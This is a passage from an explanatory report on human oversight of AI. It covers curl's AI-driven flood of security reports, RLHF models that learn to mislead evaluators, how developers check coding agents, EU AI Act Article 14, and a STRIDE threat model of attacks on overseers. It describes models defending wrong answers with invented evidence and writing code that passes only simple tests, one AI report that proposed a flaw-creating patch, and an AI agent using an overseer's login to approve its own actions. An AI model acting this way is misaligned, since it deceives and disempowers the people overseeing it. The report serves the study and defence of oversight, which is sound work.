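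Stenberg tried several ways to keep out junk reports, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming worked a little better. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

The junk then nearly vanished, though the end of the rewards may not be the main reason. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, 15 to 16% of reports were real again. Almost all of them involved AI, and most were very good. In a poll he called unscientific, developers from more than 20 other projects said they saw the same trend. Curl's rewards can't have affected those projects, so better AI models probably explain much of the change.

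The work became harder as the reports improved. Curl was soon getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. A project that gets half a report a day, with 5% of reports real, receives a real vulnerability about every six weeks. At one report a day, with 15% real, it receives one a week. Each real flaw needs a fix, a search for when it first appeared and a public notice, while a false report needs only a rebuttal. Real flaws have become a large part of curl's workload, whereas dangerous cases in the invented queue of chatbot conversations were too rare to affect the reviewers' workload. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

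So the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports through curl's normal channel for all of July 2026, and Stenberg said they felt relief within days. They feared an avalanche of reports when they reopened, but seven arrived in the first week, one of them real, according to the 8 August edition of Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026). Some people who would have reported in July may have lost interest or taken their findings elsewhere. In early September, a few days before the next release, the team had to pause its assessments again.

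The risk of pausing is hard to see while nothing goes wrong. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new scanning service, reported one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had come on 1 July, it might have waited a month. Stenberg thinks a successful attack was very unlikely, so the delay might have done no harm, but nobody could have known that before reading the report.

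Since 26 October, curl has handled all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help judge and fix them. Attackers can also read about those flaws before a fix is ready. Stenberg accepts this risk because more than 90% of reports in recent years could quickly be rated below "high" severity.

The first large test came on 5 November, when Anthropic's scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report recommended replacing correct code with a patch that would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg also complained that AI reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. A tired maintainer who skimmed that one and accepted its patch would have made curl less safe.

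### Answers that persuade the person checking them

An AI system can become good at persuading its checkers without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common training method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. The researchers asked people to judge a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts, from before and after this training, with three to ten minutes for each answer. The researchers already knew the right answers.

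After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try but failed on other inputs. The training rewarded only approval, so a convincing wrong answer received the same reward as a correct one.

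These models were small by current standards, and people with an hour for each answer would surely have caught more mistakes. But reviewers rarely have that long, and the five minutes in the invented queue is within the time limits that Wen and colleagues set.

Later evidence suggests the problem did not end with those models. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors in ChatGPT's advice misled even trained doctors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites studies of coding agents whose fixes passed the tests but did not work. Neither result comes from repeating the 2024 comparison on a current model, so they don't show whether training for approval misleads people more or less now than it did then.

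### How developers check their agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 to learn what people do when they oversee an agent as part of their job. Nearly all of the developers used coding agents several times a week or more.

Developers did much of their checking before the agent wrote any code. They listed actions it must not take, agreed on a plan with it and broke large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work, partly because small jobs finish quickly and it is easier to wait for the result. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who glanced at it were looking for obvious trouble, such as an unusually long run.

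Reviewing the result was the main check, and it was tiring. Developers found code they had not written harder to understand, and whenever they asked for a correction they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. One approved every single line. Others relied on shortcuts:

- Treating the agent's plan as a true account of what it did.
- Taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
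- Skimming the code, or the agent's summary of it.
- Trusting the agent on subjects they did not know.

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when their results agreed, though two models can easily make the same mistake.

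The researchers call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, which seems fair for a demonstration that nobody will rely on. But the agent produces the plan, the summary and often the tests, so a developer who relies on them is using the agent's output to check its own work. If training has also made that output more convincing than its quality warrants, each shortcut is least reliable where a check is most needed. A developer can get closer to independent verification by writing the important tests personally, or by running the program on cases the agent was not given.

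The study is small, and 12 of its 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. It relied on interviews, so it records what people say they do, which may differ from what they actually do. The participants were also experienced users who gave their agents fairly small jobs. Less experienced people with longer jobs probably check less. A volunteer maintainer is in a worse position still, because the agent belongs to a stranger and the maintainer had no say in its plan.

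### What might help a maintainer

Remedies for tired maintainers work very differently against the three kinds of pressure.

| Remedy | Slow trust-building, as at XZ | A flood of reports, as at curl | A public attack, as at matplotlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared responsibility | Strong if the second person is independent | Spreads the work | Gives the target support |
| Paid time | Makes it easier to turn down a helper | Strong if it pays for more reviewers | Little effect |
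| Limits on submissions | Little effect | Strong against junk, but may delay real reports | Weak, since accounts are easy to replace |
| Automated tests | Weak against deliberate concealment | Show quickly whether a flaw is real | None |
| Refusing without argument | Lets a maintainer ignore pressure to hurry | Limited, since real flaws remain | Strong |

Sharing responsibility is the obvious way to relieve an exhausted maintainer, but it is also how Jia Tan gained access to the project. Requiring two people to approve each release would have made someone else read Jia Tan's, but Collin had no obvious third person to ask. Delegating tasks such as answering questions or testing changes is safer than giving someone the power to publish.

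More funding could pay for that third person. Stenberg wants companies that use curl to pay for more developers. He already works on it full time, and his hours are still unreasonable. In July, while the project was closed to vulnerability reports, it kept supporting paying customers, but no new companies signed up. Stenberg concluded that curl's commercial users were not worried. Each company may also expect another to pay.

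Limits work best when they make bad reports expensive or difficult to send. Stenberg rejected suggestions to charge a small fee per report because international payments are a nuisance and a fee would put off some people with real findings. Asking for a short program that triggers the flaw is fairer, since anyone who has found a real flaw should be able to supply one, and persuasive writing can't make a false one work. But AI tools can now produce such programs in a prompt or two, and many of the flaws they trigger depend on combinations of settings that nobody would use.

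Matplotlib's policy protected the project by letting Shambaugh close the pull request without judging the code or arguing about it. Rejecting the change on its technical merits might have avoided the drama this time, as one reader argued, but he would then have to review every agent's submission just as carefully, and agents can send far more than volunteers can read. The drawback of the policy is that matplotlib will sometimes turn away good code.

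Curl can't refuse security reports as freely as a project can refuse improvements. Refusing an improvement leaves the software as it was, but refusing to read a report of a security flaw leaves the flaw there for someone else to find. The same difference applies to AI companies. They can turn down an application for vetted access without much explanation, and the applicant bears the consequences. But someone still has to read a flag about a possible attack, however many other flags are waiting.

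## What the EU AI Act and a German security analysis ask of human oversight

Matplotlib's maintainers chose to require a human in the loop. The European Union has made a similar requirement law for some uses of AI. Article 14 of its AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Critics doubt that people can do this reliably, and a German security analysis adds that attackers may try to stop them.

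### The duties in Article 14

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a machine, or because it has one of the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

The company that supplies the system has to build oversight measures into it, or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

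- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The article doesn't specify how many mistakes overseers must catch, how long they should have for each case or how many overseers there should be. Its clause on automation bias only requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency. Awareness alone probably changes little, since planted errors misled even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the clause's legal implications.

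A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. One of them can be the person operating the system, according to the Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. But two people who compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested face may well make the same mistake. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

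None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The amendment's text, from the Council of the European Union, mentions delays in preparing the technical standards meant to help companies comply. The phrase "effectively overseen" is vague, and those standards may or may not turn it into something an inspector can measure.

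### Whether chatbots fall under it

Whether Article 14 applies to a general chatbot depends largely on what the provider says the chatbot is for. Power or popularity alone does not bring it under the article. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes them.

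The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that widely marketed general-purpose systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise theirs for recruitment, legal research or public sector decisions. On that reading, Article 14 would cover a chatbot that its maker promotes for sorting job applications, but probably not one whose documents all clearly rule out such uses. The guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Separately, in August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to a list of digital services that face tougher safety rules (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026).

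Article 14 probably doesn't govern the review of flagged conversations about viruses or shootings. Even if a chatbot counted as high-risk because employers use it to choose staff, its overseers would check hiring decisions. The article is still worth comparing with the review of flagged conversations, because AI companies have published little about what their own reviewers must be able to do.

### Green's objection

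The best-known criticism of such rules, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), predates the final Act. It surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on how people should oversee algorithms that governments use. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others call for a person to have discretion to override the machine. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the person also understands the algorithm and weighs other information.

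Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs off on whatever the machine produces, as critics accuse Cigna of doing. The power to override often makes decisions worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of how an algorithm works can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong. In London, police officers believed a face recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

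Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green's other objection is about blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong face recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system.

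A rule that requires human oversight can make this kind of blame easier, because managers can praise an algorithm when they introduce it and then blame the human when it fails. Austria's employment service, for instance, promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it just a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a risk score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to justify those changes.

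Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned human check works. The public would then review the case, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm.

This criticism applies only partly to flagged conversations. Much of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that predict better than the people checking them, whereas reviewers in the invented queue are right to overrule the classifier nearly every time. Removing the algorithm is also unrealistic, because nobody can read 10 million conversations a day. The point about blame applies fully. If a reviewer with five minutes per case clears a dangerous user, the company can say that the reviewer made a mistake, even though its managers set that limit.

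### An experiment with biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs or loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate doing a job. They also received money that tripled in value and decided how much to give back, which simulated repaying a loan.

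The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" one considered gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" one ignored both. 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair one and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

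The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. In its summary, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

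Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow the AI algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time. So their oversight weakened the AI's influence, including its useful advice, without removing its bias from their decisions.

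The setting was artificial. The professionals earned about €4 to €6 on average for their choices, depending on how well an applicant they had chosen performed, so the experiment did not reward them for being fair. But real overseers often face the same conflict between incentives and fairness. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

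### The case for keeping the human

Defenders of human oversight accept much of this evidence. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) concede that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They recommend designing oversight deliberately and judging it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a doctor's sign-off is useful only if the doctor sometimes stops a bad decision.

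They also divide oversight into layers. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in, someone else monitors the system's results over a longer period and can have it retrained, and a compliance officer enforces legal duties. The longer view matters because some patterns are hard to see in a few decisions. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a bias against Italians would be almost invisible in one professional's 12 choices, but it showed up in the 5,724 choices that people made with the generic AI. Similarly, an AI company can't expect a reviewer to notice from a single day's flags that the classifier is missing a whole type of threat.

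The Act also addresses part of Green's objection. Article 14 treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so a supplier cannot offer a human check in place of a sound system. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system can still be high-risk under the draft guidelines when a human is involved. A company therefore couldn't escape the rules by having someone sign off on the system's decisions, though it might avoid a ban on solely automated decisions that way.

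Human oversight sometimes works. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, and Green mentions a similar result from a US child welfare programme. But the Parliament Magazine article also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It argues that the Act should require tests of human oversight.

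Both sides could agree on such tests, but they disagree more about what to do when nobody has run any. Green would keep the algorithm out of high-stakes decisions until there is evidence that the human check works. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system, but does not itself require proof that they catch its mistakes. Green's position seems stronger where an agency can easily carry on without the algorithm, and weaker for screening chatbot conversations, where the alternative to an untested reviewer may be no reviewer.

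### Oversight as a target

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) considers people who deliberately make overseers fail, whereas most of this debate assumes that overseers fail by accident. It mainly argues that once safety depends on an overseer, attackers have a reason to target the overseer. Five of the seven researchers work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The other two, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, also worked on *Keeping an Eye on AI*, so the paper comes partly from people who already study human oversight.

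The paper starts from four conditions for effective oversight, which it takes from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues:

- Knowledge: the overseer understands the AI system and what an intervention would do.
- Power to intervene: the overseer can actually change or stop what the system does.
- Self-control: the overseer is in charge of their own actions, which exhaustion, drink or a threat can prevent.
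- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job properly, unlike a malicious recruit or someone whom bad working conditions have made indifferent.

Article 14 covers knowledge and power in some detail, but its list of abilities doesn't mention exhaustion, threats or bribes. The bribed support workers at Coinbase would have met most of its requirements because they understood the system and could use it, which is also why they were worth bribing.

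Ditz and colleagues look for weak points by treating oversight as a computer application and mapping who sends what to whom. Users send questions to the AI system and get answers back. The overseers receive information about how the system is behaving, and can correct the system or shut it down. They pass this information to their own software, which helps them interpret it. They also receive complaints directly from users, guidelines from an outside advisory board, and instructions from managers, to whom they send reports.

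The map marks five boundaries where information crosses between parties with different powers, since security experts look for attacks there. Four of them involve the overseers. The map also shows three ways into the system: the users' login, the overseers' login and the managers' access. The managers' access is easy to overlook, but an impostor who has it could give overseers orders without stealing their passwords.

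### Six kinds of threat

Ditz and colleagues then go through the map with STRIDE, an established checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. This table gives simplified examples and the countermeasures the paper recommends for each threat.

| Threat | Example | Condition most clearly at risk | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (using a false identity) | An attacker acts in an overseer's name with a stolen password | Self-control | Training, encryption, software that detects intruders |
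| Tampering (altering data or software) | Someone changes what the overseer's software shows | Knowledge | A record of the software's components, simulated attacks |
| Repudiation (breaking rules without leaving proof) | A bribed overseer makes a forbidden change and alters the log | Fitting intentions | Anti-bribery policies and training, transparency, simulated attacks |
| Information disclosure (reading private data) | An outsider intercepts a case on its way to the overseer | None of the four, but users lose privacy | Encryption |
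| Denial of service (making something unavailable) | A flood of traffic shuts down the overseer's software | Knowledge and power | Traffic filtering, software that detects intruders |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining extra powers) | An AI system gets enough access to undo an overseer's command | Power | Simulated attacks, transparency |

The attacker in several of these cases could be the AI system itself. Ditz and colleagues cite research in which language models pursued goals their users did not intend, and warn that an AI agent might use an overseer's login to approve its own actions. The workarounds Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1 make this more plausible. The defence is to keep overseers' passwords and logs where the AI system cannot access them.

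The paper's worked example is an eye clinic where AI helps doctors interpret scans of the retina. If an attack disabled the clinic's network, the scanner could keep working on its own, but doctors would lose the software they use to check its results. The clinic would have AI without effective oversight, and would have to decide whether to keep scanning.

Oversight at the clinic can also fail without an attacker. The doctors who use the AI to make diagnoses also oversee it, so reporting one of its mistakes could mean revealing their own. Ditz and colleagues recommend spreading oversight among several parties. AI companies should likewise have a different reviewer recheck old decisions, because someone who cleared an account last month is the wrong person to judge whether that was a mistake.

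### An invented review desk

The paper is about AI systems in general, though it briefly mentions staff who watch a mental health chatbot's conversations for signs of danger. The illustration below applies the paper's map to the invented company with 10,000 flags a day and 139 reviewers.

The overseers are the reviewers, and the users are the people chatting. The reviewers' software shows the queue, the flagged conversation, the account's history and perhaps a summary written by an assistant program. Managers decide whether to call the police, and outside experts advise on the criteria. Users reach the reviewers directly through appeals.

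Tampering with the reviewers' software would be more serious here than the paper's map suggests. The map shows information reaching the overseers before their software, an order Ditz and colleagues chose to emphasise the people. At the review desk, information reaches the software first, and reviewers see only what it shows them. If someone altered the software to leave out part of a conversation, a careful reviewer could reason soundly from the rest and wrongly clear the case. The assistant program has a similar weakness because it summarises text the suspect wrote, possibly to influence the program.

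The company could keep the original conversations in a separate store that the review software can't change, and compare a random sample with what reviewers saw. It could also let reviewers open the original whenever a case is serious. Adding test cases to the queue would help too. If they made up a tenth of the queue, about 1,111 should reach reviewers each day. Software that secretly dropped 1% of all cases would lose about 11 of them, and anyone counting them would notice. But the company couldn't use the test cases to detect software that hid only one particular account.

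An attacker could also deny service by overloading the reviewers with harmless conversations that trigger flags, so that they fall behind even though the software still works. Ditz and colleagues discuss flooding networks and crashing software, but not this kind of attack. In Naito's model, the share of the work that overloaded reviewers can do properly is the reviewing time available divided by the load. If an attacker doubles the queue to 20,000 flags, that share falls to half, and reviewers must either leave half the flags unread or spend two and a half minutes on each instead of five. If the unread half is random, the classifier and reviewers together catch about 33% of dangerous conversations, down from 66%.

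Hiring is too slow to help against a sudden flood, so the company would have to reduce what reaches its reviewers. Naito proposes a cap on the load that reviewers accept, with a wait linked to the sender's identity for anything beyond it. A plain cap would be dangerous for safety flags, because a real threat could be among those turned away. Grouping flags by account is safer. If the 10,000 extra flags came from 200 accounts, reviewers could treat them as 200 cases, which at half an hour each would take 100 hours instead of 833. An attacker could respond by using more accounts, so this defense also depends on how hard it is to open accounts in bulk.

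The company could also decide in advance how to handle unread flags. It might sort them by severity, keep some reviewers free for the most serious, and restrict access for the users who triggered those until someone has looked. A flood of flags would then mostly delay people instead of letting a dangerous user carry on unnoticed. Nearly all of the delayed people would be harmless, so the company should restrict access only for the most serious flags.

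### A list without frequencies

The German paper classifies threats but does not estimate how often anyone attacks overseers, how often such attacks succeed or how much harm they do. Ditz and colleagues call their list a starting point and advise organisations to work out for themselves how easy each attack would be and how much damage it could cause. Without those estimates, a company can't tell from the table whether to spend money first on encryption or on a second reviewer.

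The paper also does not test its countermeasures. Encryption and traffic filtering are well established for ordinary computer systems, and there is little reason to think they would work worse for a reviewer's computer. The case for training is much weaker. The paper recommends simulated phishing campaigns, but such training barely helped in the large hospital study.

The paper's six general countermeasures also don't include calling back on an independently found number or requiring a second person whom the first cannot choose, both of which would have helped in several documented cases. A company that followed all six exactly could still give a customer's data to someone using a hacked police email account.
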